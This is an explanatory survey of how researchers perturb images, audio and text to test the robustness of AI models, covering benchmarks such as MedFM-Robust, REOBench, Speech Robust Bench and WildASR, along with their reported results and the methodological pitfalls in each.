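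*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds 28 medical perturbations to 12 generic ones. The CT perturbations imitate the streaks around metal implants and the false darkening in the middle of dense tissue. MRI scans get uneven brightness and the ghost images that appear when a patient moves. X-rays get scattered radiation, wrong exposure and grid lines, and endoscopy images get reflections and bubbles. Such perturbations need careful design. For example, many digital X-ray systems rescale brightness automatically, so too little radiation shows up mainly as grain, which an operator that only darkens the image would not reproduce.

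To make the severities comparable, Cui and colleagues adjusted each perturbation until the picture's structural similarity to the original (1 means identical) fell into one of five bands. The mildest band was 0.90–0.98 and the most severe was 0.50–0.59, which some perturbations could not reach. They then tested MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two models that outline structures in medical images. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover. MedSAM, with all its weights retrained for each task, lost the following amounts on average.

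| Images and structure | Clean IoU | Loss, generic | Loss, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.953 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Brain tumours in MRI | 0.878 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Optic disc | 0.952 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Optic cup, the hollow in the disc | 0.907 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Growths in endoscopy | 0.862 | 0.046 | 0.031 |

These losses are small, and the medical perturbations do more harm only on images of the skin and the eye. Cui and colleagues report that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were medical, led by movement during retinal scans and by light reflections, and suggest that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risk. But the outlining experiment used only 19 types of perturbation, so the worst 15 had to include most of them. The retraining method mattered at least as much. The average loss across both models was 0.048 with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training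 only a small set of added weights, and 0.025 when all the weights were retrained.

Models that answer questions about medical images had larger losses. Gemini-2.5-flash had the best clean accuracy, 67.0%, and lost 36 points, while GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3. Motion blur and Gaussian blur did the most harm on this task, around 8 points each. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Gemini's 36-point loss unless they exclude Gemini, so the Gemini result needs an independent check. When the task was to draw a box around a named structure, MedGemma, retrained with LoRA, fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Compression and Gaussian noise did the most harm on that task, about 33 points each. Ordinary blur, noise and compression therefore harmed performance on the language tasks more than scanner-specific artefacts did.

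### Stained tissue

Before pathologists examine a slice of tissue, a laboratory colours it with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The colours vary with the recipe, the timing and the scanner that digitises the slide. Cui and colleagues imitate this variation by shifting the hue, saturation and brightness of the whole picture. This changes both dyes together, whereas leaving a slide too long in hematoxylin changes mainly the hematoxylin colour.

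Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, separate the dyes first. A dye lets through a fixed share of the light, so if one layer passes 50%, two layers pass 25%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum:

−log(I/I₀) ≈ h·H + e·E + r·R

I is the colour of a pixel and I₀ is the full brightness of the light. H and E are the colours of the two dyes, h and e are their amounts at that pixel, and r·R is a small remainder. To imitate another laboratory, the program replaces the amounts or the colours with values measured there and converts the sum back into a pixel, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged.

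The replacement values came from PLISM, a collection of images of tissue that researchers stained in 13 ways and photographed with 13 devices. Schoenpflug and colleagues chose four conditions from it: the weakest staining, the strongest staining, the pair of dyes most alike in colour, and the pair most distinct. They applied these to slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer and ran 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

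On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The new staining barely affected the typical model, with median changes of at most 0.6 points (hundredths of AUC). Dyes of similar colour did the most harm, lowering the median model's AUC by 0.57 points and the worst model's by 7.8. Strong staining gave 127 models their best result, while only 65 did best on the original slides. Models with a higher AUC tended to be more stable, but the correlation was weak. The ten models that were both accurate and stable had almost the same AUC on the original slides, 0.902 to 0.911, but the gap between a model's best and worst staining ranged from 0.009 to 0.024. The stability test therefore revealed differences between these models that their AUC on the original slides did not.

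The simulation may be milder than daily practice. It shifts every slide to the same target amounts or colours, which also removes some of the variation between slides. A laboratory whose staining drifts from week to week would give a model slides with varied staining. The original slides also covered a wider range of colours than the four reference conditions.

Testers can measure the effect of differences between scanners without simulating them, by scanning the same slide on several machines. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used such a dataset in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* and found that large pretrained pathology models still depend on the scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training that raised ten models' average score on a robustness index for scanners and staining from 0.72 to 0.87, without reducing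 their performance on other tests. Parts of a slide can also be out of focus because tissue is slightly uneven. The staining protocol does not cover this problem, nor does it cover folds and air bubbles.

### Satellite and aerial images

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on high-resolution overhead images with twelve perturbations at five severities. Some perturbations are specific to the domain, including cloud, haze and data gaps. The gaps imitate the missing stripes in images from the Landsat 7 satellite since part of its scanner failed. Others, such as Gaussian noise, are generic. The tasks included identifying the type of scene, labelling every pixel and finding objects.

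The figures below are for the larger version of GeoRSCLIP, a model trained by matching aerial images to text. Each task uses its standard metric, on a scale from 0 to 100: accuracy for scene classification, mean IoU for pixel segmentation and mean average precision for object detection.

| Perturbation | Scene type | Pixel labels | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 57 | 70 |
| Cloud | 96 | 53 | 65 |
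| Haze | 96 | 49 | 66 |
| Data gaps | 96 | 41 | 65 |
| Black and white specks | 93 | 37 | 56 |
| Motion blur | 71 | 51 | 62 |
| Change of scale | 77 | 55 | 57 |

The most damaging perturbation depends on the task. Motion blur was worst for scene recognition in 15 of 16 tests, and a change of scale was worst for object detection in seven of the eight models (GeoRSCLIP is the exception, by one point). The specks were worst for pixel labelling in five of the eight. This pattern is plausible because a detector learns how large a car or ship usually looks from above, while a model that labels single pixels has trouble when those pixels are wrong. Cloud, an obvious hazard for satellite images, lowered GeoRSCLIP's scene-recognition score by one point. Thicker cloud could lower it further, since it could hide the ground altogether.

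The training method also made a large difference. Models trained mainly to reconstruct hidden parts of images were much more fragile at classifying scenes than models trained on pictures and text. Averaged over all perturbations, the reconstruction models lost more than 20 points of scene accuracy, while the others lost between 4 and 8. Motion blur cut the accuracy of one reconstruction model, SatMAE++, from 91% to 29%. Li and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes a model depend on fine local detail. In their results for pixel labels, however, the reconstruction models had the highest scores even after perturbation.

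A very small loss of accuracy can be a warning sign. When Li and colleagues asked models questions about the pictures, LHRS-Bot had the smallest average loss, only 0.16 points. But its accuracy was 35.72% both on clean pictures and under seven of the nine perturbations. The most likely explanation is that its answers depended little on the pictures.

In later work, *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) reports an average score of 69.0 for object detection under the REOBench perturbations, five points above the best model in the original study. About three of those points come from a higher score on clean images and two from a smaller drop under perturbation.

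### Driving and robots

A car's camera looks through weather and often through dirt. Hendrycks and Dietterich's spatter operator imitates rain or mud on the lens by covering parts of the picture. The mixing formula used for clouds would be more physically realistic with a soft-edged mask, because a splash so close to the lens is out of focus and looks like a smudge. Mud also stays in the same place in the picture while the road moves past, so a system that tracks objects from frame to frame may lose a cyclist each time he passes behind the smudge. Drawing new spatter on every frame would make the problem look easier than it is.

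Robots that work indoors face other problems, such as glass, glare and clutter. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into sixteen types, grouped under material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, and tests sixteen vision-language models on about 7,200 examples. The models answer multiple-choice questions or point to an object or a free space. Some pictures come from existing datasets, some are new photographs, and others are ordinary pictures altered with image-editing software. The software can make changes that no simple formula can, such as turning a steel cup into a glass one. But it may also change more than the tester intended, so six annotators checked whether the original questions still fitted.

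Only the edited pictures allow a comparison of the same question before and after.

| Model family | Before editing | After editing | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 16 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0 |

InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 appear robust only because they gave so few correct answers before the images were edited that their accuracy could hardly fall. Qwen3.6's accuracy fell the most but was still the highest after editing.

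The best model scored 58.1% on the whole benchmark. Every model scored lowest on either stacked objects or soft objects that had changed shape, such as folded cloth. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 22% on stacks and 66% on pictures with a local patch of glare. But most of the pictures have no unaltered version to compare against, so the questions about stacks may just be harder. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1 scored only 46.2% and 44.8% overall, but Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have lowered the scores of models that work through a problem before answering.

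All sixteen types concern the scene in front of the camera, so they leave out faults in the camera itself, such as a cracked lens, dead pixels or a loose cable. A robot that bumps into things will eventually have one of these faults. The camera failures in COCO-Degradation, an object-detection benchmark by Becker and colleagues, would be a natural addition.

### Scientific figures

Thousands of pixels in a photograph of a dog carry the same information, but a chemical diagram may depend on one short line, and a graph on a minus sign. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) therefore tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about figures from chemistry and mathematics. They blurred the figures, lowered the contrast, rotated them and cropped them to the centre. They also removed progressively more of each figure from the top, bottom, left or right to see which part a model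 depended on.

Their score combines the relative loss of accuracy with three other measures. The first is a drop in the variety of answers, which detects when a model starts choosing the same option, such as C, for everything. The second weights errors by seriousness, according to whether they involve misread text, spatial mistakes, faulty reasoning with symbols or misunderstood meaning. The third measures whether the model's stated confidence has become less reliable. Rehman and Shafique found that high accuracy on clean figures did not reliably predict stability, and that different perturbations led to different kinds of error.

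Cropping is the hardest of the perturbations to interpret, because if the missing strip contained an axis label, a careful chemist could not answer the question either.

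## How are audio recordings perturbed, and where do audio models fail?

Each sample in a digital recording represents the air pressure at the microphone, and speech models usually receive 16,000 samples per second. Most image operators make little sense for audio. When two people talk at once, the pressures of their voices add at the microphone, whereas a near object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. Walls reflect each sound after a slight delay, so it overlaps with the sounds that follow. Telephone lines and small loudspeakers remove some frequencies.

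### Adding noise

To mix a noise n into a recording x, the tester scales the noise by a factor α and adds the two:

y = x + αn, with α = √(Px / (Pn · 10^(SNR/10)))

Px and Pn are the average powers of the recording and the noise, meaning the averages of their squared samples, and SNR is the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Suppose Px = 0.01, Pn = 0.04 and the tester wants an SNR of 10 dB. The recording must then have ten times the power of the noise, so the noise power must fall from 0.04 to 0.001, a factor of 40. Multiplying the noise by α multiplies its power by α², so α = √(1/40) ≈ 0.158. For 0 dB, where the recording and the noise have equal power, α would be 0.5.

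The speech-to-noise ratio depends on where the tester measures the power. If a speaker pauses for half the recording, the average speech power over the whole file is half the power during speech, so a mixture labelled 10 dB has a ratio of about 13 dB while the person is talking. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech recorded from across a room, therefore measures the ratio only during speech. It does so after simulating the room, because the room changes how much of each sound reaches the microphone.

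Two noises at the same signal-to-noise ratio can also cover different parts of the speech. White noise, the generic choice, has equal power at all frequencies. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, half the power lies above 4 kHz, where it mostly covers consonants such as "s" and "f". Background chatter covers the same frequencies as the target voice and contains words that a model may transcribe by mistake.

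### Rooms

A room's effect on sound can be captured by bursting a balloon in it and recording the result. The microphone picks up the direct bang, then a few separate reflections, then a dense tail that fades away. This recording is (nearly) the room's impulse response, h. Every sample of speech sets off its own copy of h, and the microphone receives the sum:

y(t) = Σ h(τ) · x(t − τ)

Reverberation is a convolution, like the blur operator for images, except that it smears sound only forward in time. The usual measure of severity is RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. If a room has an RT60 of 0.6 seconds and the sound fades evenly, a loud vowel is only 10 dB quieter a tenth of a second later, when the speaker may already be on a soft consonant.

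Testers can measure h in real rooms or compute it. The common image-source method treats each wall as a mirror and adds an imaginary sound source behind it for every reflection. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in WildASR, a test of speech recognisers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One test varies RT60 from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. Another keeps the room fixed and moves the microphone to 4, 8 and 16 metres from the source, which weakens the direct sound relative to the reflections. Sixteen metres is severe, since the longest distance in Saini and colleagues' fourteen furnished rooms is under 14 metres and the average is 4 metres.

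The image-source method ignores how sound bends around furniture. Saini and colleagues simulate the sound waves themselves up to 2 kHz and use the simpler geometric approach only above that. They compared their simulation with 44 impulse responses measured in an office. Speech recognisers made about as many errors with the measured responses (29.0% of words on average) as with the simulated ones (27.7%). This is good evidence for using simulated rooms, but it comes from a single office, and most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells acoustic simulation software.

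### Telephones, overload and lost packets

G.711, a standard for landlines and internet calls, uses 8,000 samples per second, which can only carry frequencies below 4 kHz. One version of it then compresses each sample x, on a scale from −1 to 1, before rounding it to one of 256 levels:

F(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

Logarithmic encoding gives quiet sounds finer steps than loud ones. GSM, the older mobile standard, saves more data by describing the voice with a simple model of how people produce speech, so it handles other sounds badly. To perturb a recording, the tester runs it through the codec and converts it back to 16,000 samples per second, but this doesn't restore the lost frequencies. As with JPEG, the tester can use the real software instead of an approximation.

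Clipping occurs when a sound is too loud for the hardware, which cuts off everything beyond a limit c:

y = max(−c, min(x, c))

Tay and colleagues set the clipping threshold c so low that it flattens the top 40% of amplitude values. *The Audio Degradation Toolbox and Its Application to Robustness Evaluation* (Mauch and Ewert, 2013) clips only 3% of the samples to imitate a phone held up to a loudspeaker. Both settings are called clipping, but they probably represent quite different events.

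An internet call travels in packets that typically hold about 20 milliseconds of sound each. The simplest way to imitate packet loss is to set the samples in randomly chosen packets to zero. However, networks tend to lose several packets in a row, which can remove a whole syllable, so scattered gaps are too mild a test. Filling short gaps with silence is too harsh, because call software usually fills them by extending the previous sound.

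### Pitch, tempo and speakers

Playing a recording 1.25 times as fast shortens it by a fifth and raises its pitch by nearly four semitones. Software can also change the pitch or the tempo alone. If the timing changes, time-stamped labels must be adjusted to match. For example, if a radio station speeds up a song by 2%, a beat labelled at 60 seconds moves to 58.8 seconds. Mauch and Ewert's toolbox corrects such labels automatically.

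No simple formula turns one accent into another, or an adult into a child, so testers usually collect recordings of different speakers. They then have no original version of each recording to compare it with. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares accented speakers with people reading audiobooks. It keeps only accented recordings that an automatic quality measure rated as clean, but the texts and microphones still differ, so the drop in performance is not due to accent alone. A speech synthesiser can avoid this problem by reading the same text in another voice, but Tay and colleagues warn that synthetic speech lacks the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real speakers, so it can make recognisers look more reliable than they are.

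Emotion has the same difficulty. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) groups recordings by the speaker's emotional state, and groups English accents in three ways, including native versus non-native and standard American versus all others. Several groupings are sensible because an average over all non-native speakers can hide one accent that a recogniser handles very badly.

### Why not perturb the spectrogram?

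Many audio models first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It looks like a picture, so it is tempting to blur it or add noise to it with the image operators. This usually gives a sound that no microphone would record. When two sounds with strengths |X| and |N| meet at one frequency, the combined power is

|X + N|² = |X|² + |N|² + 2|X||N| cos φ

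where φ is how far their waves are out of step. Two equally strong sounds can have four times the power of one, if their waves line up, or cancel completely. An ordinary spectrogram discards this timing information, so a tester who adds two spectrograms gets twice the power every time. The time windows behind a spectrogram also overlap, so changing one column without its neighbours may produce a grid that matches no sound at all.

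Perturbing the waveform also lets a tester give the same altered recording to every model, even though models use different features and some, such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0, take the waveform directly. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) describes an attack on a genre classifier that treated spectrogram frames as images, and a later attack on an instrument classifier that changed the waveform. Only the waveform attack produces a recording that someone could play to the system.

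### Word error rate

A speech recogniser's output is rarely all right or all wrong, so testers count the edits needed to turn it into the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a model transcribes "turn off the heating" as "turn of the heating now", there is one substitution and one insertion, so the word error rate is 2/4 = 50%. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, testers generally count characters instead of words.

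The word error rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of words. If the speaker says "stop" and the model outputs "thank you for watching", the transcript has one substitution and three insertions, so the rate is 400%. A model that outputs nothing scores 100%. Saini and colleagues report values above 100% without capping them, because they are a sign that a model is generating words that nobody said.

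The word error rate for a test set is usually the total number of errors divided by the total number of words, so a few transcripts in which the model keeps producing extra words can dominate the result. The rate also weights all words equally, although for a voice assistant that carries out commands, hearing "delete all" instead of "delete" is much worse than missing a "please".

### Early tests on music

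In 2013, music researchers still tested mostly on clean recordings. Mauch and Ewert's toolbox offered 14 basic operators for perturbing audio, which users could chain together, and six ready-made chains that simulated real situations. "Live recording", for example, applies the impulse response of a large hall and adds a little noise. "Vinyl" applies a record player's frequency response and adds crackle and a slight wobble in speed.

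They tried the chains on a commercial service that identified songs, using 100 rock and pop tracks.

| Version | Songs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 |
| Strong MP3 compression | 100 |
| Added noise at 10 dB | 80 |
| Phone held up to a loudspeaker | 5 |
| Vinyl | 4 |
| Radio broadcast | 3 |
| Live recording | 0 |
| Played through a phone's speaker | 0 |

The service failed on almost everything a listener might record in a bar or from the radio, although people could still easily recognise the songs. Testing only with noise would have made it look fairly robust. Its designers intended some sensitivity, because they wanted it to tell different versions of a song apart.

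The chains also helped explain failures. Two programs that find the beat in a song had median scores of 0.92 and 0.94 out of 1 on clean recordings, but only 0.65 and 0.77 in the simulated hall. The weaker program begins by locating the start of each note, and Mauch and Ewert suggest that it detected early reflections as extra notes.

In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, Sturm (2014) used perturbations to check whether systems score well for reasons unrelated to their task. The horse was Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reacting to cues from his questioners. A genre classifier might similarly score well because the jazz recordings in its dataset share some quirk of sound that has nothing to do with jazz. Sturm's test changes the sound in ways that don't matter for the task, such as making some frequencies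 slightly louder or quieter. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* reports that such filtering could push genre accuracy down to the level of guessing or up to 100%. Sturm concluded that three leading systems had earned excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

A tester has to choose the filters according to how the system responds to get both extremes. The test is therefore adversarial and can't predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose on an ordinary, badly adjusted stereo. It does show that the original score measured something other than recognising genres. Later tests found similar weaknesses. *¿El Caballo Viejo? Latin Genre Recognition with Deep Learning and Spectral Periodicity* (2015) showed that tempo changes of at most 6% made a deep-learning system for Latin genres do much better or much worse, which suggests that the system relied on exact timing.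 In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings and found signs that a genre classifier depended on how the instruments were tuned.

Other models use sound to detect events, such as an explosion in a shaky video. *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the sound and the picture of surveillance-style videos in which a model has to detect violence. Its audio perturbations include bit errors, reverberation and random dropouts. The benchmark's "level" is the share of test videos that are altered, not the strength of the perturbation, so a level of 50% means that half of the videos are altered.

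### Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues wanted a speech-recognition counterpart to ImageNet-C, the image benchmark. Their benchmark has 114 perturbations, mostly at four severities, applied to English audiobooks, English talks and Spanish audiobooks. The perturbations include white and everyday noise, room acoustics, filters, changes of speed and pitch, and adversarial attacks. The benchmark also includes real recordings of accented speakers, meetings and dinner parties, since these conditions are hard to simulate. Some of the special effects, such as tremolo, come from music production and would rarely occur on a telephone line.

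The main measure is the rise in word error rate compared with clean speech. Before averaging over scenarios, Shah and colleagues divide this rise by an estimate of how much worse the recording sounds, so the same rise counts for more when the recording is only slightly degraded. The table gives these normalised losses for four of the English recognisers. Parakeet and Canary are from Nvidia, and Whisper is from OpenAI.

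| Model | Clean WER | White noise | Everyday noise | Rooms and echo | Accents | Distant microphone at meetings and parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 2.7 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 26.0 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 |

The first three models cope about equally well with white noise, but all of them do badly when the microphone is across the room from several people talking. White noise degrades Parakeet slightly less than Whisper, but real rooms and echo degrade it more than twice as much. Whisper large-v2 came first here, although it was tenth on a popular public leaderboard for speech recognition at the time. Canary led that leaderboard but came fifth here, largely because of echo, real rooms and changes in speed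 and pitch.

The normalisation makes it risky to compare columns. Accented recordings sound clean, so the normalisation divides their losses by a small number and makes them about three times as large. In the most extreme case, Canary's normalised loss on accented Spanish was about 700, while its word error rate rose by 205 points. White noise sounds terrible, so the division changes its figures much less. The distant-microphone figures are also close to unnormalised percentage points, so the gap between that column and white noise is real. The range of everyday noise levels is unclear, because the main text gives 40 down to 10 dB and the appendix gives 30 down to 0 dB.

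Larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made only a small difference. The models ranked differently in their resistance to attacks. wav2vec 2.0 large lost the most in every column of the table, but its error rate rose by only 31 points when attackers searched for a separate perturbation for each recording, compared with 69 for Parakeet.

Models that handle both English and Spanish were generally more robust in English. On the normalised scale, everyday noise degraded Whisper large-v2's performance about four times as much in Spanish as in English, but white noise only about twice as much. The results for men and women were less consistent. Models tended to do worse for women on the audiobooks in both languages, but worse for men on the talks, meetings and accented speech. Which group the models appear to disadvantage could therefore depend on the dataset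 used.

### Newer speech recognisers

The models in that benchmark predate 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that white noise at 10 dB had little effect on recognisers' overall word error rates, while strong reverberation raised them for some models.

Saini and colleagues had 15 people record sentences in a room without echoes, then placed the recordings in simulated rooms with one or two background sounds. Because the speakers and sentences stay the same, differences between conditions come from the acoustics. The results cover the 15 leading systems.

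| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no room | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The error rates of the best and worst systems differ by less than two points on close speech, but by almost 29 points in a noisy room. In that room, a signal-to-noise ratio near 10 dB, which barely affected recognisers in the white-noise test, goes with an error rate of about 20%. The two experiments used different speakers and models, but a likely reason for the higher error rate is that the noise here consists of real sounds and the room has already blurred the speech. If the speaker also walks around, the mean error rate rises by another one to three points.

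Tay and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers in four languages, on casual conversation and on sentences read aloud. The table shows how many percentage points each perturbation added to the average error rate, first for conversation and then for reading. Error rates are per word for English and per character for the other languages.

| Perturbation | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
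| Reverberation | 12 / 5 | 11 / 5 | 26 / 10 | 27 / 10 |
| Distant microphone | 6 / 12 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 8 | 21 / 13 |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 1 / 6 | 2 / 1 | 9 / 2 | 5 / 3 |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 3 / 1 | 10 / 2 | 14 / 5 | 28 / 2 |
| Clipping | 11 / 12 | 23 / 10 | 32 / 9 | 27 / 13 |
| Gaps filled with noise | 68 / 3 | 10 / 5 | 119 / 5 | 121 / 7 |

The last row is the most surprising. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady noise, each at most 0.4 seconds long, between pieces of speech. The noise covers none of the words, so a person would have almost no difficulty following them. But in Japanese and Korean conversation, the total error rate reached about 140%, which is possible only if models inserted a great deal of text that nobody spoke. The standard test, which adds noise on top of speech, would have missed this failure. A few transcripts with very long insertions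 could account for much of the error, so it would help to know the share of recordings with invented text.

The most damaging perturbations also differ by language. In Korean conversation, the mobile codec added 28 points and the landline codec only 5, so a Korean call centre would want to know whether its customers call from mobiles or landlines. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, every perturbation added fewer points to reading than to conversation. In English, a distant microphone, a landline and clipping added more to reading than to conversation. A company that tests its recogniser on people reading aloud could therefore badly misjudge how well it handles ordinary conversation.

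WildASR also includes real recordings of young children, older adults and people with regional or foreign accents, but only in English and Chinese, because suitable recordings in the other two languages are scarce. Tay and colleagues removed very noisy recordings so that age and accent would be the main difficulty. They found that a model that was robust in one condition or language was not reliably robust in another.

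### Language models that take audio

Large audio-language models use an audio encoder to convert sound into a form that a language model can process. They can transcribe a recording and answer questions about it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes their environmental robustness, which covers noise, room acoustics, accents and speaking rate, from their stability when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers.

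*VCB Bench* (2025) tests models on spoken conversation. Echo, changes in speaking speed and elderly voices lowered most models' scores the most. GLM-4-Voice fell from over 80 points to below 40 under these conditions. Grammatical mistakes and mispronounced words had fairly mild effects, perhaps because a language model can infer the intended word from context. Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat scored high on clean speech and lost little when the speech was perturbed.

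Severe noise still makes these models much less accurate. In *EchoDistill* (2026), another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, answered 76.6% of questions correctly with clean audio and 59.3% with noisy audio. The paper's training method, which teaches a model to respond to noisy audio as it would to the clean version, raised the noisy score to 62.9%, closing about a fifth of the gap. Some of the experiments used a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the wanted sound, so part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. The model may also have answered some of the noisy questions correctly from their wording alone, and running the same questions with silent audio would show how many can be answered that way.

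Some speech models receive their input from a neural codec, a trained network that compresses sound into a short series of symbols, and perturbations can cause errors there too. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) added everyday noise, white noise and reverberation before compression, then measured how well the words, the speaker's identity and the emotion were preserved. SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec were much more vulnerable than other codecs. A codec that resisted noise well at high data rates did not necessarily resist it at low ones, so testers have to use the same rate as the finished system.

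Silence is also a useful test. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) notes that audio-language models tend to invent an answer instead of expressing uncertainty when a recording contains only silence or heavy noise, and that hand-written instructions alone do not make them reliable across different perturbations. Word error rate can't measure this failure on silent recordings, because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. The tester has to count how often the model claims to have heard something.

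## How is text perturbed, and where do language models fail?

Text is made of discrete characters, so testers can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts, as they can when they darken a photograph by 1%. They usually set the severity of a text perturbation by the number of words or characters they alter, or by giving each one a fixed probability of change. The size of an edit doesn't always match its effect on meaning. Changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" becomes "not", while putting a whole question into capitals can leave its meaning intact.

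### From letters to tokens

Most language models do not receive letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own, and the tokeniser builds everything else from fragments. Suppose a vocabulary contains "discovered" but not the typing error "discovred". The tokeniser might then produce:

| Text | Tokens |
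|---|---|
| discovered | discovered |
| discovred | disc + ov + red |

The model looks up a separate list of numbers for each token. The missing letter has replaced one list, which was used many times in training, with three others, one of which normally represents a colour. The model has to work out from the context that the three tokens form one word. It often can, because its training text also contained typing errors, but it had fewer examples of rare errors to learn from. Swapping characters that look identical can have the same effect. Computers encode the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as different characters, so replacing one with the other can split a word into several tokens without any visible change.

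However, the number of extra tokens predicts the harm poorly. In one of Tran's examples, doubling some of the spaces in a question raised the count from 7 tokens to 9 and turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In another, changing "of" to "off" left the count at 20 but still changed the answer.

### Characters, words, sentences and format

| Level | Perturbation | Example | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
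| Characters | Neighbouring key | weather → wearher | A finger that lands slightly to one side |
| Characters | Similar shapes | modern → modem | Software that reads scanned pages |
| Words | Similar sounds | their → there | Dictation, or careless spelling |
| Words | Synonym | big → large | Another writer's vocabulary |
| Sentences | Paraphrase | "What does a barometer measure?" → "What is a barometer for?" | Another user with the same question |
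| Sentences | Dialect | "She usually works Sundays" → "She be working Sundays" | A speaker of African American English |
| Format | Case | Paris → PARIS | Caps lock |
| Format | Spacing and line breaks | A line that ends in mid-sentence | Text copied from an email or a PDF |
| Format | Option order | The right answer moves from B to D | Another version of the same exam |

One operator can produce both generic and domain-specific perturbations of single characters. It replaces each character c with another character c′ with probability P(c′ | c). The perturbation is generic if every letter is equally likely to replace every other. To imitate typing errors, the tester allows only neighbouring keys as replacements. To imitate scanning errors, the tester runs the scanning software on pages whose text is known and estimates the probabilities from how often it misreads each character as another.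 Real errors also include dropped, doubled and swapped letters, and scanning software confuses groups such as "rn" and "m", so a more realistic operator must also insert and delete characters.

The right probabilities also depend on the language. French and English keyboards place different keys next to each other. Many people who write Chinese type the pronunciation and then choose from a list of characters, so a typical mistake is choosing the wrong character with the same pronunciation. An operator based on neighbouring keys would not produce this kind of error.

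Dictation errors are difficult in another way, because the wrong word is usually a real word and a spelling checker may miss it. One way to produce them, used for the question-answering benchmark NoiseQA, is to have a speech synthesiser read the sentence aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe it. Synonyms are easier to generate but often unnatural. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) took its synonyms from a lexical database, and "precious stone" became "valued rock".

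Paraphrases usually come from a language model or from translating a sentence into another language and back. Both methods tend to make the wording tidier than what real users write. Simple word substitutions are not enough to reproduce dialect. "She be working" describes a habit, so an operator that replaced every "is" with "be" would turn a statement about what someone is doing now into one about what they usually do. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a benchmark of patients' descriptions of their symptoms, notes that language models handle ordinary slang and typos well but can misunderstand unusual slang and rare dialect phrases.

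Reordering the options works only for multiple-choice questions, and the tester must update the correct letter to match. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put the right answer in every position once. If a model tends to choose A when it is unsure, its accuracy will be highest in the rotation that puts the right answer at A. Reordering tests for this bias more than it imitates anything users do to their questions.

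### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested models that translated French, German and Czech into English. They scrambled letters, simulated typos, and inserted real mistakes taken from collections of corrected writing. Both the artificial and the human errors made the translations much worse. Training on artificial errors gave little protection against human ones, so a model that copes with scrambled letters may still fail on ordinary misspellings.

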